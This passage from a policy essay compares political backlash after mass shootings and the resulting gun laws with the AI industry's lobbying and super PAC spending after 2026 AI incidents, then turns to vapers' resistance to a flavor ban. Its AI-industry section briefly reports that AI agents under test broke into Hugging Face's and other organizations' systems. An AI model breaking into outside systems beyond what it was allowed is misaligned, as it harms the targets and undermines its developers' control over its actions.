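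After losing in the legislature, gun-rights supporters then turned to the state constitution's recall provision, which was a century old and had never been used to remove a legislator. On September 10 voters removed John Morse, the Senate president, by 51 to 49 percent, and Angela Giron of Pueblo by 56 to 44, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado lawmakers ousted in recall election over strict gun laws*. Republicans who opposed the new laws took both seats.

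Money doesn't explain the result very well. Lincoln Daily News reports that Morse and Giron received about $3 million in contributions, far more than the petitioners raised, though some independent groups did not have to report their spending. The NRA put in at least $362,000 and Bloomberg $350,000, according to The Week's *Colorado's recall vote*.

It is also unclear whether voters were rejecting the laws themselves. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, said in *Rocky Mountain Rebuke* (2013) that the two senators had acted against their constituents' will. A Quinnipiac poll that August found that 82 percent of Colorado voters supported wider background checks, while voters split evenly on the magazine limit, according to HuffPost's *State Sen. John Morse Has 'No Regrets' After Support Of Gun Control*. The association's claim is therefore more believable for the magazine limit than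 for background checks, although a statewide poll can't show what voters in the two districts thought. Turnout was low, partly because a court ruling on candidates' deadlines kept officials from mailing ballots to all voters as they usually did.

The recalls removed two legislators from office, but the laws stayed in place. Democrats kept control of the legislature, and Evie Hudak, a third Democratic senator facing a recall petition, resigned so that her party could choose her successor. In 2019 gun-rights activists started a recall campaign against Tom Sullivan, a legislator whose son was killed in the Aurora cinema shooting, because he had sponsored a red flag law. They gave up within weeks. By then the threat of recall had apparently lost much of its force in Colorado, though it may still have had some influence on legislators in states where Democrats were weaker.

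### Florida, 2018

Florida tightened its gun laws after the 2018 Parkland shooting, although Republicans held both chambers of the legislature and the Republican governor, Rick Scott, had a top rating from the NRA. On February 14, a 19-year-old killed 17 people at the high school in Parkland with a rifle he had bought legally. Six days later, with surviving students watching from the gallery, the House refused to take up a ban on assault weapons. But on March 9, Scott signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying any gun from 18 to 21, extended a three-day wait to most rifle purchases, banned bump stocks, and created a red flag law. It also paid for school security and let some school staff carry guns.

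The Senate passed the bill by 20 to 18 and the House by 67 to 50. Most Democrats voted no, largely because of the provision on armed staff, so the law depended on Republicans voting for a bill the NRA had lobbied against. The NRA sued over the age limit on the day Scott signed the bill. Scott won a US Senate seat that November.

Comparing Florida with Texas, where Republicans also controlled the state government, helps explain why Florida's Republicans acted. The gunman in Uvalde had bought his rifles legally soon after his eighteenth birthday, and victims' families spent months asking the state to raise the purchase age to 21. The Texas legislature was not in session, and Governor Greg Abbott declined to call it back. A bill to raise the age cleared a House committee in May 2023, almost a year after the attack, but missed the deadline for a floor vote. Florida's legislators were in the last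 weeks of their annual session when the shooting there happened, and the students were soon outside their offices. Texas voters and politicians are also somewhat more conservative on guns, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

Florida has since loosened other gun rules, letting teachers carry guns and, in 2023, ending the permit requirement for carrying a concealed weapon. The state House has repeatedly voted to return the age limit to 18, but the Senate has not agreed. The limit also survived a court challenge, which the US Supreme Court turned away on June 30, 2026 (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court turns away cases testing firearm age restrictions*).

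### Virginia, 2019 and 2020

A city employee killed 12 people in a municipal building in Virginia Beach on May 31, 2019. Governor Ralph Northam, a Democrat, called a special session on gun laws for July 9. Republicans, who narrowly controlled both chambers, ended it after about 90 minutes without voting on a bill. Democrats won both chambers that November, and UCLA Anderson Review credits Everytown's money with helping them win.

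Gun owners mobilized far more after the election than after the killings. Within weeks, county boards were declaring themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries", often in front of overflow crowds, and more than 100 Virginia counties, cities and towns eventually did so. The movement had started in rural Illinois in 2018 and took its name from the "sanctuary" cities that limit cooperation with federal immigration officers. Some boards only stated their opposition, while others promised not to spend local money enforcing laws they considered unconstitutional. Virginia's attorney general, a Democrat, said the resolutions had no legal effect.

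On January 20, 2020, about 22,000 people attended the Virginia Citizens Defense League's annual gun-rights rally in Richmond. Governor Ralph Northam had banned guns from the Capitol grounds, citing threats of violence, and thousands stood outside the fence with rifles. The rally was peaceful.

The legislature went ahead, and by April it had passed background checks on all gun sales and a red flag law, and had restored a limit of one handgun purchase a month that the state had repealed in 2012. A ban on assault weapons passed the House by three votes but failed in a Senate committee, where four Democrats joined the Republicans. That bill would have made it a crime to keep larger magazines that people already owned, whereas the laws that passed mostly affected future sales. The protests may have influenced the four Democrats, although the senators could have had their own doubts.

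Republicans won back the governorship and the House of Delegates in 2021, but Democrats held the Senate and the laws stayed. A state judge in Lynchburg, however, ruled in 2020 that the background-check law unlawfully kept 18- to 20-year-olds from buying handguns, because it required private sales to go through dealers, and federal law bars dealers from selling handguns to people that age. In 2025 he blocked the background-check requirement altogether.

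### Congress in 2022

On May 14, 2022, an 18-year-old white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The Uvalde attack followed ten days later. The Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 65 to 33, the House passed it 234 to 193, and President Biden signed it 32 days after Uvalde, on June 25.

All 50 senators on the Democratic side voted for the bill, and 15 Republicans joined them, compared with four in 2013. Only two of the 15 were running for re-election that year, and four were retiring. The NRA had also been weaker since its legal troubles began, but it still opposed the bill. Gun owners were angry too, and delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed John Cornyn, the party's lead negotiator, while he was still working on the text.

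The measures the negotiators left out probably mattered at least as much. In early June the House had passed a bill that would have raised the age for buying semiautomatic rifles to 21 and banned the sale of large magazines, but it had no chance in the Senate. The final Act included neither measure, nor checks on all private sales, so most gun owners could see that it took nothing from them. It did create new federal crimes for gun trafficking, bar more people convicted of violence against a dating partner from owning guns, and spend billions of dollars on mental health and school safety.

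The Act's funding proved easier to reverse than its gun rules. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $1 billion in school mental-health grants under the Act, and a group of states sued to restore them.

### Australia after Port Arthur

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. John Howard, a conservative, had been prime minister for less than seven weeks. Australia's constitution leaves gun laws to the states, so Howard needed their agreement to tighten them. Their police ministers agreed on May 10, 12 days after the attack, and the states then put the agreement into their own laws.

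The National Firearms Agreement banned most private ownership of semiautomatic rifles and of semiautomatic and pump-action shotguns. It required owners to register every gun and to show a "genuine reason" for having one, and self-defense did not count. The federal government bought back about 650,000 guns and paid for them with a one-time increase in an income tax. When some states hesitated, Howard threatened a referendum to give the federal government control of guns.

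Tens of thousands of gun owners and their supporters marched in Melbourne, and Howard wore a bulletproof vest to address a hostile crowd in rural Victoria. His coalition partner, the rural National Party, lost support in Queensland. In the 1998 state election there, the new One Nation party, which opposed the gun laws among much else, won nearly 23 percent of the vote and 11 seats. But no major party would promise these voters a repeal. In *NSW Opposition leader Kellie Sloane claims “farmers and sporting shooters” not risks* (2026), Simon Chapman, a public-health scholar who had campaigned for such laws before the Port Arthur attack, recalls how quickly the main parties united after it.

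The restrictions on semiautomatic weapons remain in force, but Australians have bought many other guns since. Reuters' *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reports a record 4.1 million guns in the country in 2025. That is more than before Port Arthur, though the population has also grown by about nine million.

### Australia after Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police say the accused, a father and son, were inspired by Islamic State. The father, whom police killed, legally owned six guns.

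New South Wales passed a law on Christmas Eve, ten days after the Bondi massacre. It limits each person to four guns, or ten for farmers, and requires every licence holder to join a gun club, according to Dubbo Photo News' *New rushed firearm laws penalise regional people*. On January 20, the federal parliament passed a law that restricted imports, limited licences to citizens and set up a national buyback, according to Bloomberg's *Australia to buy back guns, toughen laws after Bondi massacre* (2026). The vote in the lower house was 96 to 45, with conservatives opposed.

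Rural legislators and farmers objected that the laws punished people who had done nothing wrong. Phil Donato, a state legislator quoted in Young Witness' *Reforms prompt regional caution*, said that no research supported a limit on the number of guns a person may own. The attack gives his argument some support, because a limit of four would still have left the father enough guns for two attackers. The government bases its argument more on theft. It estimates that thieves steal a legally owned gun in the state every day, The Point's *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback* (2026) reports.

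More than 98,000 people signed a petition asking for laws that distinguish licensed owners from terrorists, and the rush of signatures reportedly crashed parliament's website, according to Young Witness' *Cooke*. About one in 33 of the state's 8.5 million residents, or roughly 260,000 people, has a gun licence. The signatures equal more than a third of that number, though people without a licence could sign too.

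The party consensus broke within a year. The state's opposition Liberal Party had supported the law in December, but AAP's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the party's leader, Kellie Sloane, promised to freeze the buyback until an inquiry had finished and to lift the limits for farmers and competition shooters with a genuine need. The police minister called this a "stunning backflip" and linked it to One Nation, which was campaigning for full repeal. One Nation's state leader, Mike Newman, is running in Cessnock, a mining seat that Labor has lost only once, in 1988. People often attribute that loss to the Labor government's attempt to tighten gun laws after two mass shootings in Melbourne, according to HeadTopics' *One Nation NSW Vows to Repeal Gun Laws and Block Coalition Deal*.

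The national buyback has largely stalled. By October only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined. Conservative governments in Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory had declined, as Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings* reports, but Labor-run Victoria had stayed out too. One reason is that the federal government wants the states to pay half this time.

In New South Wales the buyback opened on November 2, with every available appointment booked. The new limits already apply to anyone buying a gun, but officials are still writing the rules for owners who exceed them, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*. The next state election is due in March 2027, so voters may decide the limits' future before the state has enforced them on existing owners.

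### What separates the laws from the failures

Party control explains more of these outcomes than anything else. Virginia is the clearest example. The same governor proposed gun laws after the same shooting to two legislatures, and only the Democratic one passed them. Where reform needed conservative support, in Florida, Congress and Australia, agreement came within about a month. Speed may help because legislators vote before opponents have organized, but a fast vote can also mean that legislators already agreed. After Bondi, rushed lawmaking became one of the opponents' main complaints, which suggests that speed also has a drawback.

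Organized survivors lobbied in Washington in 2013 and in Texas in 2023 and lost both times, so their lobbying can't be enough by itself. It may sway a legislature that is already wavering, as Florida's seems to have been.

Every American legislature works under the Second Amendment, so it can't explain why some American bills passed and others failed. It has more effect on which laws last. In June 2026, on the day it left Florida's age limit alone, the Supreme Court agreed to hear two cases on bans of semiautomatic rifles. Reason's *Supreme Court Begins Answering Lingering Questions About Constitutional Constraints on Gun Control* (2026), which takes the gun-rights side, estimates that Americans own more than 30 million of these rifles, which strengthens the "common use" argument against the bans. *The Supreme Court case that could change America's gun laws* (Totenberg and Arcuri, 2026) dates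 the arguments to the week of November 30. A ruling against the bans would threaten the central parts of the New York and Connecticut laws, whereas Australian courts have no comparable right to apply.

The number of people who own the regulated item also matters politically. The American laws that passed with many Republican votes mainly affected young buyers or people with a record of violence. According to Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*, about 18 percent of licence holders in New South Wales own guns they could sell to the buyback. That is roughly one resident in 180. But the 2013 Senate amendment failed even though it would have taken no one's gun, after opponents persuaded many owners that a registry would follow.

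The table covers a handful of cases, chosen because of how they ended, and several conditions changed together, so it can't show how much each condition contributed.

| Case and result | Party control | Time since the attack | Organized survivors | Constitutional right to guns | Owners of the regulated item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2013: failed | Democratic Senate, short of 60 votes; Republican House | 4 months | Yes | Yes | No one lost a gun; applied to many private sales |
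| New York, 2013: passed | Democratic governor; a coalition of Republicans and breakaway Democrats ran the Senate | 32 days | Little time to organize | Yes | Owners of up to a million rifles, who could keep them |
| Connecticut, 2013: passed | Democratic, with Republican support | 111 days | Yes | Yes | A minority of owners, who could keep their guns |
| Colorado, 2013: passed, then two recalls | Democratic | 3 months after Sandy Hook, 8 after Aurora | Yes | Yes | Many owners of larger magazines, who could keep them |
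| Florida, 2018: passed | Republican | 23 days | Yes, students | Yes | Few: mainly buyers aged 18 to 20 |
| Virginia, 2019: failed | Republican legislature, Democratic governor | 6 weeks | Some | Yes | Varied by bill |
| Virginia, 2020: passed, without the rifle ban | Democratic | 10 months | Some | Yes | Mostly future buyers |
| Congress, 2022: passed | Democratic, needing 10 Republican senators | 32 days | Yes | Yes | Few: mainly buyers under 21 |
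| Texas, 2023: failed | Republican | Almost a year | Yes | Yes | Few: buyers aged 18 to 20 |
| Australia, 1996: passed | Conservative, with Labor support | 12 days to a national agreement | Campaigners already active | No | Owners of about 650,000 guns, who had to give them up |
| New South Wales, 2025: passed, now contested | Labor, at first with Liberal support | 10 days | Some | No | About 1 resident in 180 |

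## How the AI industry responded to the incidents of 2026

The gun laws that roused opponents threatened people who owned or sold guns. AI companies and their investors could lose money under strict AI laws, so they might also organize after a disaster. The AI incidents of 2026, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm, are an early and partial test of this.

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, later disclosed several cases in which its models had broken into outside organizations during tests, some as early as April. None of these incidents caused mass casualties.

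### What the companies did and asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its newest model, describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises.

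Gun makers don't stop production after a mass shooting, but they usually have no direct part in the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for the systems that did the harm, so they had legal and commercial reasons to prevent another incident, whatever they thought about regulation. Their pauses are fairly good evidence that both companies took the incidents seriously, but weaker evidence of what either would accept from a government, because each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

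Both companies also publicly supported outside rules. They endorsed a letter on AI safety that industry employees released in July, and they backed AI laws in California. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the main dispute among political groups that work on AI as whether one federal system should override state laws. A company that calls for national rules might sincerely want binding ones and also prefer them to fifty sets of state rules. OpenAI's support for the California laws is some evidence that it was not simply trying to avoid state regulation.

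In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of AI progress, but other powerful people saw less need for change. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Late that month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

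On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that they promised internal controls, supervision by their boards and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It may make a law easier to pass by getting companies used to audits, or it may reduce the pressure for one. Companies that had disagreed about a slowdown two weeks earlier all signed it, which suggests that it required little of them.

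### The campaign against SB 1047

The industry had fought hard against an AI bill two years earlier, although no incident had set off that fight. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, sponsored SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm.

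OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would burden start-ups, discourage companies from releasing models that others could build on, and regulate at the state level what Congress should regulate nationally. Supporters, including several eminent AI researchers, said it mostly asked companies for precautions they had already promised to take. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was.

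This reaction fits Meyer and Staggenborg's theory, since the bill was close to becoming law. Andreessen Horowitz's founders later financed a national political organization, so some of the money in the 2026 elections came from people who had begun organizing against AI laws long before agents broke into Hugging Face. That makes it harder to tell how much of the spending was a response to the incidents.

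### Super PACs on both sides

That organization is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 as a super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future argues for a national approach to AI rules, and its stated mission includes opposing "policies that stifle innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It works through an affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

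The AI industry modeled its new political group on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding allies in both parties. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), critics and reporters compared the new group to the NRA, which had also taught politicians to fear a single-issue donor.

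Leading the Future resembles the NRA more in its intention than in its organization. NOTUS reports that the group's main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, or $50 million in total, whereas the NRA depended on dues from millions of members. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations don't show what OpenAI wanted as a company.

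Public First, a network that supports stricter AI rules, launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both parties. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and was its only disclosed donor, since the law does not require the nonprofit to name others.

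Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a restricted gift can free other donations for campaigns. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Critics could also fairly say that Anthropic, as a leading AI company, has commercial reasons to shape the rules its competitors must follow.

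In June, two Democratic operatives started a third group, Guardrails Alliance, with support from union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). It had only about $400,000 at the end of the month.

All of these groups existed before the July intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June. Groups favoring looser rules had spent $22 million, and groups favoring stricter ones nearly $28 million.

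Much of this money went into one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written a major AI safety law, was running for Congress. Think Big spent $8.3 million opposing him and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39, despite the larger sum spent supporting him, so the result is poor evidence that the money decided the race.

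### Donations after July

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, which suggests that the incidents did not frighten opponents of regulation into giving more. Brockman also cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* attributes his decision to strong criticism from OpenAI employees after the Bores race, which took place before the July intrusion. In October, Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

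OpenAI's employees pushed in the opposite direction from the NRA members who revolted in 1977. They had no vote in Leading the Future, but Brockman needs them to keep working for OpenAI. An organization that depends on a few rich donors can lose much of its expected income when one of them changes his mind.

The donors may have felt threatened despite the lack of donations. Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by June and still had $31.5 million in its main account at the end of that month, so it may not have needed more. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) puts the whole network's cash at $34 million in its latest report before the election. Like the gun-rights PACs, the network could react by spending its savings.

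Leading the Future did spend some more, announcing $2 million for Republican Senate candidates on September 16. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told the Daily Caller News Foundation (*So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*) that the money reflected the growing importance of the debate over AI policy. Leading the Future is also linked to a new super PAC, Building the Future, which promotes data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Hashim and Irwin report that Building the Future had no donations to declare by the end of September but was spending money in October, so some donors evidently gave after the incidents. These donors may have been more concerned about local opposition to data centers than about anything OpenAI's agents had done.

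The groups that want stricter rules gained more. Anthropic had given the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million by mid-July. That month, the nonprofit announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress. By the end of September it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, so Anthropic must have given about another $20 million after mid-July.

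However, most of the $80 million came before the incidents. One of the group's leaders told Axios in April that it held more than $50 million, so it raised at most about $30 million between April and September, and some of that probably arrived before July. A company's second $20 million gift, made in the same year as its first, may also have been planned in advance.

### Lobbying before and after July

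OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying from July to September. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimates their combined spending at $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The amounts in the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. According to Infobae, an exact comparison isn't possible because Nvidia reports under a different legal definition of lobbying.

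Comparing the two AI developers' lobbying spending with what each spent earlier is more reliable. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

| Federal lobbying in 2026, $ millions | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
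| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Both | 2.58 | 3.17 | 3.64 |

Their combined spending rose by $0.59 million in the second quarter and by $0.47 million in the third. If it had kept rising by the same amount each quarter, it would have reached $3.76 million:

3.17 + (3.17 − 2.58) = 3.76

The actual total was $0.12 million less, so the incidents did not produce a visible jump. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, spent about $0.15 million more than its own straight-line projection, and Anthropic spent $0.27 million less. Two earlier quarters are weak evidence of a trend, though, and hiring one or two more lobbying firms could account for differences this small.

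AI lobbying spending was already rising before the summer, and POGO describes the summer's increase as the continuation of an upward trend. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record fourth quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both set company records for lobbying spending (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)).

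Government action had affected both Anthropic and OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. Export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June took some of its models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI also faced government delays to a new model. The export controls gave Anthropic a reason to lobby before the intrusion.

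The subjects that companies lobbied on show some influence from the incidents, though the total amounts they spent do not. OpenAI's filing for July to September lists cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Anthropic's lists children's online safety, export controls, and a bill to make data centers pay their own electricity costs. Nvidia's lists 6G networks and quantum computing as well as AI, which suggests that much of the increase in its lobbying spending had little to do with the incidents (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026)).

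These filings list the subject a company lobbied on but not its position, so a company that wanted a strict law on safety evaluations would report the same topic as one trying to weaken it. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was describing lobbying and campaign donations together, and his claim is clearly wrong for donations, since Public First spent more than Leading the Future. Total lobbying by large technology companies is much bigger, however. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million from July to September, slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported combined.

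### The November midterms

Both networks spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. By October 20, Leading the Future had reported spending about $26 million on the primaries and $8 million on the general election, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News. Groups seeking stronger safeguards had reported $32.1 million for the primaries and $6.9 million for the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

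Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and may still be forming their views on AI. Both may be true. But Public First also held back, so fear of defending looser rules can't be the whole explanation. Its supporters may also have worried that voters would distrust any money from an AI company.

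| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | A national framework with lighter rules | Stricter rules, with states free to set their own |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Donations from July to September | None reported by its main committee | About $20 million more from Anthropic, to the nonprofit arm |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
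| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win rates in the last row are misleading because a super PAC can raise its rate by spreading small sums among candidates who are almost sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as a "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could have won 41 of 48 races by backing 40 candidates in safe seats and winning one of eight close races. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and several of its riskier choices lost.

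The most expensive of these races was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million on it, according to UA.News, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) interpret the results as a rejection of the AI industry. But Democrats did well across the country that year, and voters had many other reasons to choose them. Without a comparison between races that had AI money and similar races that didn't, it is hard to say how many votes the issue changed.

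Some supporters of AI regulation did win. Scott Wiener, whose bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, will enter the House with help from Public First. The group's co-founder Brad Carson called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But seven of the 17 candidates the group backed lost, and it had spent the most on Bores.

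The industry's political spending also won less agreement than donors might have hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Politicians will do this if they fear voters more than donors, and Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted in NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's spending.

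Leading the Future may not need many allies to stop a bill. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt responded to the results by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which he presented as a reason for supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. The same rule blocked background checks in 2013, so the industry could still prevent a federal law even if most voters disagreed with it. But the AI industry, unlike gun-rights supporters in 2013, has not shown it can mobilize large numbers of voters.

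### Why this is a weak test

Opponents of AI regulation did not visibly rush to give money after the incidents, and lobbying, which was already rising, kept rising. But the incidents differed from a deadly disaster in ways that probably reduced the reaction on every side.

The public can picture the victims of a mass shooting, and the victims' families can lobby legislators. The breaches of 2026 mainly harmed companies. They also became known in stages, because Anthropic disclosed some of them months after they happened, which makes them weaker focusing events in Birkland's sense. An AI system that killed hundreds of people in a day would attract far more attention, and legislators would have to answer to the victims' families.

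The opponents also had less to fear than they would after such a disaster. American Action Forum counted at least 99 bills related to AI in the current Congress, according to POGO, but the president had refused "brakes" and the Senate's 60-vote rule still applied. Few donations that summer is therefore roughly what Meyer and Staggenborg's theory predicts, but it doesn't show how the same donors would behave if a strict bill had 58 Senate votes. The campaign over SB 1047, which needed only the governor's signature to become law, suggests that they might be much more active.

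The public also had little to defend. A gun ban threatens to take guns from their owners, but the White House accord and the companies' pauses did not take away chatbots that ordinary users relied on. The reaction in 2026 therefore came mainly from companies and rich donors, who could lose money, rather than from users, who might organize for reasons other than money.

During the same months, local fights over data centers, fears about jobs and an approaching election also affected how much people gave and what politicians said. Researchers try to isolate the effects of school shootings in particular counties, but nobody can do the same for the Hugging Face intrusion because there is only one national series of donations and no unaffected country to compare it with.

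The public records are also incomplete. Nonprofit arms on both sides can hide their donors. Bot Mutiny reports that more than $30 million of Leading the Future's spending went through new Delaware corporations. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center complained that this hid which firms ultimately received the money, but the Federal Election Commission had too few members to act on the complaint.

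Most of the records of AI money available so far cover less than three months after the July intrusion, whereas dues and donations to gun groups kept changing for years after Sandy Hook. Lobbying reports for October to December, due in January 2027, will be the first to cover the period after the accord and the election.

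## Users who defend a product against regulation

No AI disaster has yet tested whether AI users would fight a law as gun owners do. The closest precedents come from vapers and TikTok users, who resisted proposed bans in 2019 and 2024. Some evidence also comes from what AI users did when a company withdrew a chatbot they liked, and when the government punished a company they sided with.

### Vapers and the flavor ban

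In the summer of 2019, American doctors began reporting severe lung injuries among people who vaped. By the following February, federal health officials had counted about 2,800 cases that led to hospitalization or death, including 68 deaths.

President Trump proposed a ban on most flavored e-cigarettes in September 2019, saying he wanted parents to know how common vaping had become among teenagers (AP, 2019). Investigators linked most of the lung injuries to an additive in cannabis cartridges, which the ban would not have covered. Vapers could therefore argue, much as gun owners do after a shooting, that the government was about to punish people who had nothing to do with the harm.

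Vapers used the slogan "We Vape, We Vote" on Twitter, on the White House comment line and on the steps of state capitols. KFF Health News' *‘We Vape, We Vote’* presents the new restrictions as attacks on vapers' "way of life", much as NRA editorials presented gun laws. The consumer group CASAA organized calls and emails to the White House. The hashtag #WeVapeWeVote became so common that people accused the accounts using it of being bots, according to Vaping360, a trade site with an interest in stopping the ban. Mark Block, a political operative, started a PAC for vapers and sent postcards to mobilize them in two congressional campaigns.

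The campaigners' best argument was about votes. Paul Blair, of the conservative group Americans for Tax Reform, told White House and campaign officials that the suburban parents Trump hoped to please were unlikely to vote on vaping alone, but that angry vapers might. Trump had won Michigan by about 10,700 votes in 2016, so he could have lost much of that margin if a few thousand vapers had stayed home. AlterNet's *Trump backs down from national ban on flavored e-cigarettes* (2019), citing the New York Times, reports that allies of the industry showed Trump polls of his own voters in battleground states. One of Trump's campaign pollsters had produced such a poll for the Vapor Technology Association, a trade group.

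On November 4, the day before officials were due to announce the ban, Trump refused to sign the memo approving it, according to The Week's *Trump has reportedly backed away from e-cigarette flavor ban*. Two White House and campaign officials told AP that he had become convinced the ban would alienate voters he needed. Vapers rallied in Washington the following weekend, as Britschgi (2019) reported for Reason in *At D.C. Rally, Activists Want Trump to Know That They Vape*. The rally came too late to explain Trump's refusal, but the calls, the hashtag and the polls all came before he refused.

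WHYY's *Politics, industry backlash, stall White House ban on flavored vaping products* attributes the stalled ban to both industry pressure and electoral politics. The two are hard to separate, because the threat came from users' votes but a trade group's polling helped make it believable.

The vapers' victory was partial. In December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, from 18 to 21. In January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would act against flavored cartridges other than tobacco and menthol. It spared disposable e-cigarettes and the liquids for refillable devices, which are the main business of many vape shops. As with the gun laws that passed with Republican votes, young buyers lost the most and the adults who had organized lost less. For much of the industry the reprieve was temporary, because from 2021 the FDA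 rejected the great majority of applications to sell flavored e-cigarettes, and the Supreme Court sided with the agency in 2025.

### TikTok's message to its users

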